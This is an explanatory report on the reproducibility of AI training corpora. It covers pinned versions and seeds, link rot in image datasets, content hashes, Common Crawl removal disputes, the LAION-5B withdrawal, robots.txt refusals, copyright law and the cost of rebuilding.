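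Recording the seed would help but might not be enough. The program assigns random numbers to documents in some order, so changing how it groups the documents could change every choice. Always taking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but rounding differences can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. When Zhang and colleagues tested how well models could repair the faulty programs, they always took the most likely token but still processed the programs one at a time, because processing several together did not give exactly the same results.

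Differences earlier in the pipeline also affect what the model is asked to write. Nvidia's team generated text from its best and worst pages and skipped those in the middle to save time and computing. If a small change in a classifier's score moved a page out of the top group, the corpus would lose all the text the model had written from that page.

The practical solution is to save the generated text. Nvidia did this, and Common Crawl hosts the dataset, so anyone can get the same 1.9 trillion tokens, although probably nobody could generate them again. Keeping the prompt, the model version and the source page for each passage would also let others check whether a rewritten fact was in the original. A developer who can't publish the generated text, perhaps because it stays too close to copyrighted pages, has no equally good alternative.

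### What to pin for an exact rerun

Pinning something means naming its exact version so that it can't change later. Even developers who care about reproduction often leave gaps. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not*, promise that readers can rebuild their corpus byte for byte from the paper alone. They list each source's repository, configuration, token count and sampling weight, and they name the tokenizer and the marker that separates documents.

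Their list of sources doesn't give a revision, the code that identifies one saved state of a repository. The owner of a dataset can change it under the same name, as happened when RedPajama-V1 lost its books. The list also includes 15 billion tokens from a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, so a rebuilder needs to know which 15 billion. The team's published tokenization script may show which ones, but it can't restore an older version of the data. The promise therefore holds only while all the repositories stay unchanged.

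*Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (Sirivella, Newaz and Melo, 2026) uses a much smaller dataset. It reports the seed for splitting the data and the exact number of examples left after filtering, 47,649, but identifies the source by the date it was accessed. That date is enough only if the host keeps old versions. Comparing the number of examples is a quick way to check a rebuild, but the number could match even if the contents were wrong.

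*SwaFlow* (2026), which describes a suite of open language models, is a better example. The release includes the seed, the mixing weights, the file layout, and a list of every input file with its revision and checksum. A program regenerates the plan for ordering the data and checks it byte for byte. The developers also traced 170 training sequences back to their source documents and got exactly the tokens that the model had trained on. However, their plan starts from a finished corpus, so it covers mixing and ordering but not the earlier stages, where most of the variation arises.

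For a pipeline that starts from raw web captures, an exact rerun would need all of the following.

| Part of the pipeline | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Raw input | Snapshot names, file paths and checksums |
| Software | Exact versions and settings of the extractor and every other library, preferably as a saved copy of the whole software environment |
| Filters | Blocklists and trained classifiers as files, with cut-offs as actual scores and any rounding rules |
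| Near-duplicate removal | Hash functions and seed, the order of the documents, how the developer grouped them, and the rule for choosing a copy |
| Other random steps | Every seed and the random number generator that used it |
| Work by language models | The ratings and generated text themselves, with the prompts and model versions |
| Mixing | Source revisions, weights, tokenizer and the final order of the documents |

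All of these items except the generated text are small files or single lines of text. Developers can easily record these while they build the corpus, but may find them impossible to recover later, as Zhang and colleagues did with their missing Python seed. Someone who only wants an equally good corpus could do without much of the list, since changing the seed or the hardware is unlikely to affect a model's average score much.

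Publishing hashes of each stage's output would also help. RedPajama-V1's developers published hashes for their final files, which can show that a rerun has gone wrong but not where. With hashes from after extraction, filtering and near-duplicate removal, a rebuilder could find the first stage that differs and fix it before running the rest.

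## Whether the sources can still be fetched

Rebuilding a corpus requires the original input, even for someone who knows every setting and software version. Unless the developer released the text or images, anyone rebuilding the corpus has to fetch them again from the live web, from an archive of dated web page copies, or from an archive that files each item under a hash of its content. The live web is the least reliable of these sources, but many large image datasets depend on it because their developers publish only image addresses and captions.

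### How many addresses still work

The Pew Research Center found that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. If pages disappeared at a constant rate, that would be about 4.7% of the remaining pages each year. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) cite Pew's finding in *Public Domain 12M* as one reason not to build an image dataset out of links. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, which had saved a copy of every page that Pew counted as lost.

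When Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) needed images from LAION's lists, about 10% of the links were dead. Their paper, *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, studied whether outsiders can tell which pictures an image generator has trained on.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, downloaded from a DataComp list of 1.39 billion addresses and found 1.12 billion valid ones, or 81%. The list contained 148 million duplicated addresses, but removing duplicates from the download lowered its total by only about 3 million. This suggests that the count of valid addresses already left out most of the repeats, in which case about 90% of the distinct addresses still worked.

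The most detailed figures are in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. The researchers set out to download from 941 million DataComp addresses and had tried 372 million by 3 April 2026. The table shows the results, with the two "other" rows calculated by subtraction.

| Result | Addresses (millions) | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Usable image | 147.0 | 40% |
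| Downloaded, but the image was too small | 129.8 | 35% |
| Downloaded, but failed some other check | 6.1 | 2% |
| Server refused the request | 24.0 | 6% |
| File not found | 23.6 | 6% |
| Domain name not found | 10.9 | 3% |
| Other download failure | 30.4 | 8% |

Only the last four rows, which total 24%, are failed downloads. The researchers also rejected images under 256 pixels on the shorter side, but these were still online, and someone trying to rebuild DataComp itself would have no reason to reject them. The share of the dataset that has disappeared is therefore less than 60%.

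Even 24% may overstate the loss, because a server that refuses an automated request may still send the image to an ordinary browser. If all the refused images still exist, 83% of the addresses have survived.

The figures of 90% in 2023, 81% in 2024 and 76% in 2026 don't establish a steady decline, because they aren't directly comparable. LAION's lists and DataComp contain different images, and Dubiński and colleagues chose pictures with high scores for visual appeal, which may come from longer-lived websites than the average product photo. The two DataComp teams may have treated duplicates differently, and the 2026 figure covers only the part of the list that the researchers had reached, which may not be random. Results also depend on how often a program retries and how many websites block it. To measure the rate of loss, someone would have to check one random sample of addresses repeatedly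 with the same program.

The missing images are not a random sample of the original, because when a domain expires, all its images usually disappear together. A rebuild could lose most of its images of a little-known beetle species if they came from one enthusiast's website, even though its total size would hardly change.

A rebuilder can also hide losses by accident. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs distributed as a list of URLs. They wanted exactly 100,000 images, so whenever a download failed permanently, their program tried another URL from the remaining 1.7 million. This is a sensible way to get enough photographs, but the total doesn't show how many links had died, and anyone who repeats the procedure later will probably get a partly different set.

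### When an address returns a different file

A working address may not return the file that the developer originally downloaded. Giano and colleagues mention error pages served as images. Their program saves each download under a temporary name and renames it only after checking that it is complete. This check can catch a broken file, but not a different photograph that the website's owner has since put at the same address.

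Dubiński and colleagues needed images that Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had definitely trained on. They downloaded images listed in LAION, but could not guarantee that each one was the version used in training, because its owner might have edited it since.

An attacker might also change the images on purpose. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. Anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would have received whatever the attacker put there.

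Content hashes can detect all of these changes if the developer computed them from the original downloads. DataComp provides a SHA-256 hash for each image. A rebuilder hashes each newly downloaded file before resizing it or changing its format, then compares the result with the published hash.

This test also rejects harmless changes. If a website recompresses its photographs to save space, every hash changes, although visitors may see no difference. Suppose a list has 1,000 addresses, 800 return an image, and 700 of those images match their hashes. A rebuilder who keeps only the matches gets 70% of the original and can be sure of all of it. Keeping the other 100 images would add files that could be anything from recompressed copies to planted pictures.

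It may be reasonable to keep the changed files in a working substitute after checking them for obvious junk, but the smaller dataset without them is better for an audit. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would recover many of the images with only such harmless changes. But it can't show that two files are identical, and attackers can design images to fool it.

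A hash can also confirm that a copy found somewhere else matches the original. Dubiński and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of the images in LAION's main English dataset are duplicates, so an image that has gone from one address may well still be at another, though the rebuilder has to find it.

Hosting the images is the surest protection against link rot, but the developer needs the right to do so. Meyer and colleagues used only images whose sources marked them as public domain or released them under CC0, a licence that waives copyright as far as the law allows. They could therefore store copies of all 12.4 million images.

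Their dataset can still change. Users can flag an image for any reason, including privacy, and the team's platform hides it until a reviewer either restores it or replaces it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. A log records the change. This keeps the dataset's size and general make-up stable, but a training run from before a replacement used the original image, so repeating it requires the old file as well as the log.

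### What a Common Crawl snapshot fixes

Text corpora made from Common Crawl have a big advantage over those released as lists of live addresses, because the archive stores the pages themselves. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl that ran from 2 to 18 June and collected 2.10 billion pages in 100,000 WARC files, with a published list of every file's path. A developer who names this snapshot and uses all of its WARC files has therefore specified exactly which pages, and which version of each, went into the pipeline.

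A manifest can also point to a single capture by giving the name of the WARC file, the byte position where the record starts, and the record's length. Common Crawl's index also includes a hash of each page's content. A rebuilder can use these details to fetch the Saturn article exactly as it was on 30 November 2024 and check the copy, even if Wikipedia's editors have since changed the article.

All this depends on Common Crawl, a small nonprofit. Baack (2024) reported that it had only three employees when he studied it, and Amazon's cloud service hosts its archive. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that a single family foundation provided almost all of its funding for more than fifteen years. He wrote that post, however, in response to a more immediate threat to the archive's permanence.

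### Requests to remove pages

In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and that November a spokesperson for the newspaper said Common Crawl had complied. But the trade site PPC Land reported in *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* that Alex Reisner of The Atlantic found many Times articles still in the archive. In his investigation, published on 4 November 2025, Reisner also accused Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with paywalled articles, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

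Skrenta replied the same day, denying that Common Crawl had lied to publishers or gone behind paywalls. He said it cannot edit its WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides the old captures from its public search tools and indexes. A search that finds no captures therefore doesn't prove that the archive has none.

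A spokesperson for the Times said in 2025 that the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the newspaper's content. This is hard to reconcile with Skrenta's account, unless the newspaper mistook removal from the index for deletion or Common Crawl had made an exception.

If Common Crawl hides a page only in the index, someone rebuilding the corpus can still get it by downloading the whole snapshot or by using a manifest that already gives the page's position in the WARC file. But *MoganBert-TR* looked up its pages in the index, and anyone who repeats that search after a page is hidden will miss it. Two people could therefore follow the same instructions on the same snapshot at different times and get different pages.

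Leaving addresses out of later crawls doesn't change old snapshots, but it affects anyone who rebuilds a corpus from newer ones. The RedPajama team replaced some of Meta's snapshots with ones from 2021, 2022 and 2023. Anyone who does the same with snapshots from 2026 can expect much less news from the publishers that have opted out.

Deleting pages from the WARC files would have the largest effect. If Common Crawl cut out a record, every later record in that file would shift, and manifests listing the old positions would stop working. It could avoid this by overwriting the record with filler of the same length, but the file's hash would still change. The snapshot would keep its name in either case, so someone rebuilding the corpus without the old hashes might not notice the change.

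Publishers asked for more in 2026. On 29 April the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, wrote to Skrenta demanding that Common Crawl stop enabling AI companies to use publishers' work without permission (PPC Land, *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor*, 2026). In June, Digital Content Next, another trade group, sent a cease-and-desist letter telling Common Crawl to stop collecting protected content from the group's members and to remove what was already in the datasets (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026). In the letter, the group also complained that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and only later raised technical obstacles (Search Engine Land, *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*).

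Common Crawl publishes a register of websites whose owners have opted out. It includes the BBC, The Guardian and the Financial Times, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites. The crawls have continued, and the October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages.

The publishers object to the archive's permanence, which is also what makes it useful to rebuilders. If they succeed, in court or by agreement, old snapshots could lose pages that many published corpora came from. A developer that wants its work to remain repeatable should therefore keep a private copy of the captures as well as their hashes. It could then rerun its own pipeline, but the copy wouldn't help outsiders unless the developer could share it.

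### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Sometimes a rebuilder shouldn't try to match the original dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the largest of LAION's replacements for OpenAI's CLIP data, contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory identified 3,226 suspect entries, mostly by comparing hashes with databases of known abuse images, and a Canadian child protection organisation confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M.

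In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. Child protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, had supplied lists of addresses and hashes, so LAION could find matching entries without opening any images. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. Removing so few would hardly affect a model's benchmark scores.

An exact copy of the original dataset would include those images, which are a serious crime to possess in many countries. Even the old list of addresses is dangerous, because anyone who compares it with the new one can see which links LAION removed. LAION recommended this comparison so that people with older copies could find the same entries and delete them.

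An overlap test should therefore not count these images against a rebuild. The developer can publish when and why it removed entries, and how many, without identifying them. This would explain why a careful rebuild falls slightly short of 100% recall, though outsiders would have to trust that the developer removed nothing else.

For about eight months after the withdrawal, LAION offered no version of the dataset, so people who wanted to study models trained on it had to use copies that they or others had already made. Withdrawing the list also did not change the models that had been trained on it. Someone investigating whether the illegal images affected Stable Diffusion would still need to know what those images were, and an organisation with legal permission to handle them would have to do that work.

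### Identifying files by their content

Software Heritage is a nonprofit archive of source code started by Inria, the French national research institute for computing. It copies public projects from GitHub and similar sites and identifies each file by a hash of its content. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, used the archive to build The Stack v2, a dataset for training models to write code.

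The public version of The Stack v2 lists files without including their code. Each entry gives a file's identifier and details such as its project, its path within the project and any licences BigCode detected. Anyone rebuilding the dataset uses the identifiers to download the files from Software Heritage.

The identifier is the one that Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, computes for every file. Git puts the word "blob" and the file's length in front of the content, then computes a SHA-1 hash of the result. The rebuilder can repeat this on the downloaded file to check that it is the right one. If the file's owner later edits it, the new version gets a different identifier, and the original identifier still refers to the old version.

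The owner can also rename the project, move it to another site or delete it from GitHub without breaking the identifier. If Software Heritage closed, anyone who still had the file could supply it, and the rebuilder could use the identifier to prove that it was the correct one. But few organisations have a comparable collection, and downloading files in bulk requires an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria.

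A developer can also keep its own archive. For *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with about 192 million public GitHub projects. They saved only the latest version on the main branch of each project they retained, and recorded the revision of every file. They can rerun their filters on the same input, but outsiders who go back to GitHub for it will find that some owners have deleted their projects.

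Programmers can ask BigCode to leave their work out of The Stack, after using a search tool to check whether it contains any of their GitHub projects. BigCode removes the projects from the next version, and its terms of use require people with an older version to update. A rebuilder who obeys the terms will therefore get slightly less code than BigCode used for its own models, a deliberate difference, as with LAION-5B.

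Opting out of the dataset doesn't delete anything from Software Heritage, which handles its own removal requests. Opting out may not remove every copy from the dataset either, because an identical file in another person's project has the same identifier. In 2023, Software Heritage set conditions for developers who train models on its archive, asking them to publish the identifiers of all files they use and to let programmers opt out before training begins.

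### Rebuilding papers that nobody may republish

*Lit2Vec* uses the 31 December 2024 release of S2ORC, a set of scientific papers from Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute's academic search engine. The release contained full text for about 1.07 million of the chemistry papers the developers had selected. After cleaning, 963,697 were left, and 582,683 of those passed a licence check. The developers published their code, manifests and saved licence records, but not the papers. Anyone who can still get the same S2ORC release can run the code on it and should get the same corpus.

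The licence records matter because they can change even if the papers don't. The developers looked up each paper in Unpaywall, OpenAlex and Crossref, three services that collect information about publications. They kept a paper only if at least two services agreed on an acceptable licence and the third did not contradict them. Someone who repeated those searches a year later might select different papers. With the saved records, a rebuilder makes the same selection, including any papers that were kept because of a mistake a service has since corrected.

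The rebuilder also has to request the right release. The paper describes a download program that looks up the latest version of S2ORC, which was the right one when the developers ran the program but would now include newer papers.

The arrangement depends on Semantic Scholar continuing to offer the December 2024 release. If it stopped, the manifests would still show which papers belonged in the corpus, but a rebuilder would have to collect the papers from publishers and other websites and convert them to text again.

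## Who may collect the data again, and at what cost

Even when a page is still online, its owner may refuse to let a second collector copy it. Until 2023 few website owners objected to AI crawlers, but many now refuse them access. Anyone rebuilding a corpus may therefore need permission, money or a legal exemption that the original developer did not need.

### Robots.txt

Website owners list the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid in a text file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on each site. Each rule applies to the crawlers it names, or to all crawlers if it has an asterisk in place of a name. An owner who wants to keep out Common Crawl but stay in Google's search results disallows every page for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and doesn't restrict Googlebot. The file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it.

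In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative (2024) measured how quickly site owners began to use robots.txt to restrict AI companies. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, about 3,950 distinct domains in all, and added 10,000 random domains that appear in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to read each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

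The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. News sites changed most, with nearly 45% of their tokens restricted.

These figures are too high for most rebuilders, because the team counted a site as restricted if it fully blocked any one of seven organisations. Among C4's largest domains, restricted sites supplied 28% of tokens. Sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9%, but those that blocked Common Crawl supplied only 13.3%. Someone rebuilding C4 from a new Common Crawl snapshot would therefore have lost about half of what the 28% figure implies.

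Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, though most crawlers ignore such terms.

Longpre and colleagues predicted that another 2–4% of tokens would become restricted by April 2025, which seems to have been about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that excluding sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025 removed 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens, although their corpus and list of crawlers differed from Longpre's.

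### Blocking and paid access

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can enforce a site's refusal by blocking a crawler's requests before they reach the site. In July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers by default and asking owners of new sites whether to let them in, according to AlternativeTo's *Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default and launches Pay Per Crawl*. It also began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets owners charge AI crawlers for access.

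A year later, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced more specific defaults for new sites, starting on 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, Cloudflare would block training crawlers but still admit search crawlers. Crawlers that do both, such as Googlebot, would count as training crawlers. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on the day the defaults were due to start, reports that the company has since worked out a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and stay in search results.

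Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered beta testing on 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare bills them for it.

A university that recrawls the web for an audit may have trouble accessing sites even though it isn't training a model. Cloudflare blocks crawlers by default unless it has verified them, and Lee and Becker write that it doesn't verify any that reproduce content in full. This seems to rule out a crawler whose operator plans to publish the rebuilt corpus. Paying for access could also be expensive. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per page, the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot would cost about $2.1 million.

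In 2023, Reddit began charging heavy users of its API, the interface through which programs request posts, 24 cents per 1,000 requests. It also cut off Pushshift, an archive researchers had used to download old posts in bulk. In 2024, it changed its robots.txt to disallow most crawlers without an agreement, and licensed its posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Gokaslan and Cohen collected Reddit links for OpenWebText in 2019 without such an agreement, but anyone repeating their method today needs either Reddit's permission or an old copy of the posts.

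### How Apertus applied new refusals to old pages

Common Crawl follows robots.txt at the time of each crawl, so its 2019 snapshots still contain pages from sites that now refuse AI crawlers, except for any pages removed since. Someone rebuilding a 2019 corpus needs those pages, although their owners may no longer want anyone to train on them.

The developers of Apertus, a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, respected the newer refusals (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They ranked domains by how much text each supplied to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and selected the top million English and top million non-English ones. They checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 for rules aimed at AI crawlers. They then went through all their web data for 2013 to 2024 and deleted whatever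 those rules blocked, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept a site's pages if they couldn't retrieve its robots.txt. This default made a large difference for MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding sites known to have refused crawlers removed about 2% of the collection, whereas keeping only sites in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%.

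The team released the scripts that prepare its data and, for version 1.5, a public list of all the training datasets with their versions and licences. During the 1.5 project, the computing centre's automatic deletion rules erased part of the processed corpus, but the team could regenerate every dataset from its script. Outsiders would find this harder because some of the image datasets are lists of live web addresses.

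Even with scripts, a team can leave out data if it has no complete manifest. The first training run of the smaller 1.5 model omitted the high-quality English web pages, the maths and the code. The files were scattered across personal directories with no complete list, and the team had to restart the run.

Anyone who rebuilds the first Apertus corpus in December 2026 has to choose which robots.txt files to follow. Using the files from January 2025 would reproduce the original selection, including pages from sites that have opted out since then. Using the current files would exclude those pages and produce a smaller corpus. If those pages supplied 3% of the original tokens, even an otherwise perfect rebuild with the current files would recover only 97%.

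Websites overwrite their robots.txt files, so anyone reproducing the original selection needs old copies of those files or a dated list of what they excluded. The Wayback Machine has many of these copies, but Longpre and colleagues found gaps in its records.

Newer robots.txt files may also reflect site owners' wishes less accurately. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that Cloudflare now rewrites robots.txt to match a site's settings, and that sites funded by advertising disallow training by default. A rebuilder who applies such a file to old pages may be following Cloudflare's default rather than the owner's decision.

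### What the refusals cost in quality

Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using FineWeb-Edu as published and the other using it without the refusing sites. Over ten benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered model averaged 42.8. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine benchmarks, it averaged 41.1, against 41.4 for the unfiltered model. Each corpus had only one training run, so either difference in averages could be due to chance.

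The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, and the average was still 42.6. This may be partly because other sites republish news articles, which is why some text from The New York Times remained in the filtered corpus.

Leaving out sites that had refused hurt performance most clearly in medicine. The researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and trained it on 100 billion more. Its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, was 63.0 when the added data included medical sites that had refused and 61.4 when it didn't. On a set of public health and science questions, the scores were 46.9 and 44.5. But the gain on PubMedQA did not appear in a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens in total.

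Someone who wants a working substitute can therefore probably respect the refusals with little loss, at least for a small general-purpose model, but someone who needs the same documents can't.

### European law allows copying more readily than sharing

In the European Union, a refusal in robots.txt can have legal force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining if they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved this right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. These institutions still need lawful access, such as a university's subscription to a paywalled journal.

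A company may have copied a page lawfully in 2020, but another company that copies it in 2026 may be breaking the law because the owner has reserved their rights since then.

Both exceptions allow people to make copies but not to publish them, since EU law treats making a work available to the public as a separate right. Under Article 4, a developer may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 3, a research organisation may keep its copies securely, including to verify its results. If ten laboratories want the same corpus of copyrighted pages, each may have to collect it separately, a problem that openly licensed corpora avoid.

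German law allows a little more sharing. Section 60d of its Copyright Act lets non-commercial researchers share their copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work. That could be enough to permit an audit, but not a public release.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset of links (Grünecker, *AI and Copyright*, 2025). In December 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION under both exceptions and found that Kneschke's opt-out was not machine-readable (Freshfields). The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*).

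The ruling concerns LAION's own download. Anyone who follows LAION's links makes new copies and needs a legal basis for them. LAION could use the research exception because it is a non-commercial association that does research, but a company would probably have to rely on Article 4 and check whether rights holders have refused.

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the mining exceptions cover the training of language models. The question came up in a dispute between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. In November 2026, one of the court's advisers recommended leaving the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He discussed them anyway, partly in provisional terms. He thinks that training involves copying, and that the general legal test for copyright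 exceptions gives no reason to interpret the mining exception differently.

Open Future's *Leveraging Article 3 of the CDSM Directive to build public AI models* argues that the research exception clearly lets public institutions develop AI models, but in practice developers still hesitate. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that commissioned a study of European open-source and public AI projects, reports that copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty are holding these projects back.

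### Books3 and how developers get their copies

Someone rebuilding a corpus can identify Books3 exactly but has no lawful place to download it. The collection contained the text of 196,640 books from a pirate library. A programmer put it online in 2020, and its main host removed it in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. Meta used it for LLaMA, and the RedPajama team later took it down. If someone found a remaining copy, a matching hash would confirm that it was the same data but would not give them any more right to use it.

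American judges have disagreed about how much the source of a copy matters. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them. But he held that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic's downloads included Books3. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books from two other pirate collections.

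Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He treated Meta's downloading of the books as part of the training, and found that the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them.

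Under Alsup's reasoning, an American could lawfully rebuild Books3 by buying and scanning the books. At $15 each, the books would cost about $3 million before scanning, and many may be out of print. The result would not be an exact copy, because editions differ and scanning introduces errors.

Personal data creates a similar conflict between copying a corpus exactly and respecting people's rights. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and anyone rebuilding the corpus can easily repeat this with the same search patterns. Deletions made at individuals' request are harder to reproduce, because a developer can't publish a list of the people it removed without exposing them again. A fresh copy from the same snapshot may therefore bring their details back.

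### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is open source. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the requirement since August 2026. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used.

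| What a rebuild needs | Commission's template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content (fewer for small firms) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Exact pages and versions | Not required | Not required |
| Dates | Period of crawling | Period of collection |
| Size | A broad range | A general range or estimate |
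| Filters | A general account of some measures, such as how the developer respected opt-outs | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Code, cut-offs and trained classifiers | Not required | Not required |

These summaries are little help to someone rebuilding a corpus. The template's middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the original LLaMA corpus and one a thousand times smaller would both fall within it. A list of the main domains would help a publisher find out whether a company had scraped its site, but a rebuilder would still have to guess which pages the company took and which it kept.

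These laws are meant to inform copyright owners and the public, not to make corpora reproducible. The Open Source AI Definition requires much more, including the complete processing code. Developers can also publish more than the law requires. The Apertus team, for example, published its scripts along with a summary based on the EU template.

### Storage and computing

A rebuilder has to process much more material than the finished corpus contains. The Allen Institute started with about 200 terabytes of raw text for Dolma and kept 11. DCLM's unfiltered pool contains 240 trillion tokens and takes up about 370 terabytes when compressed. The table shows storage costs at an illustrative cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month.

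| Data | Terabytes | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, finished | 11 | $220 |
| Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot, raw captures | 93 | $1,900 |
| Dolma's raw text | 200 | $4,000 |
| DCLM's pool, compressed | 370 | $7,400 |
| 96 snapshots as large as August 2026's | 9,000 | $180,000 |

A program can rebuild FineWeb without storing all 96 snapshots at once by processing one file at a time, keeping the text and discarding the capture. Download time is harder to avoid. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the August 2026 captures would take almost nine days to download, and 96 snapshots of that size would take well over two years. Renting computers in the Amazon data centre that hosts the archive is more practical.

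Processing costs depend on the filters. Even the rerun of C4, which used a single snapshot, cost thousands of dollars. Hugging Face needed about 6,000 H100 hours to run its educational classifier over FineWeb, or about $15,000 at $2.50 an hour. It spent another 80,000 hours, or about $200,000 at the same price, on experiments to choose FineWeb's filters. A rebuilder with the published settings can skip those experiments, so releasing code saves rebuilders that money.

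An individual can keep the finished Dolma on one large hard drive and search it, but would struggle to rebuild it. A university group could probably afford to process a few snapshots or a corpus in one smaller language. Rebuilding something as large as FineWeb or DCLM's pool is realistic for companies, well-funded nonprofits and national computing centres. Few of them could also afford to test the rebuild by training a large model on it. The Apertus team, for example, used up to 4,096 GPUs to train on 15 trillion tokens.

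Who can get the data depends on the law as well as money. Google can pay for Reddit's posts, which most universities can't afford to license. But a European university with lawful access to a news site may copy its articles for research even if the publisher has opted out, whereas a company would then need the publisher's permission.
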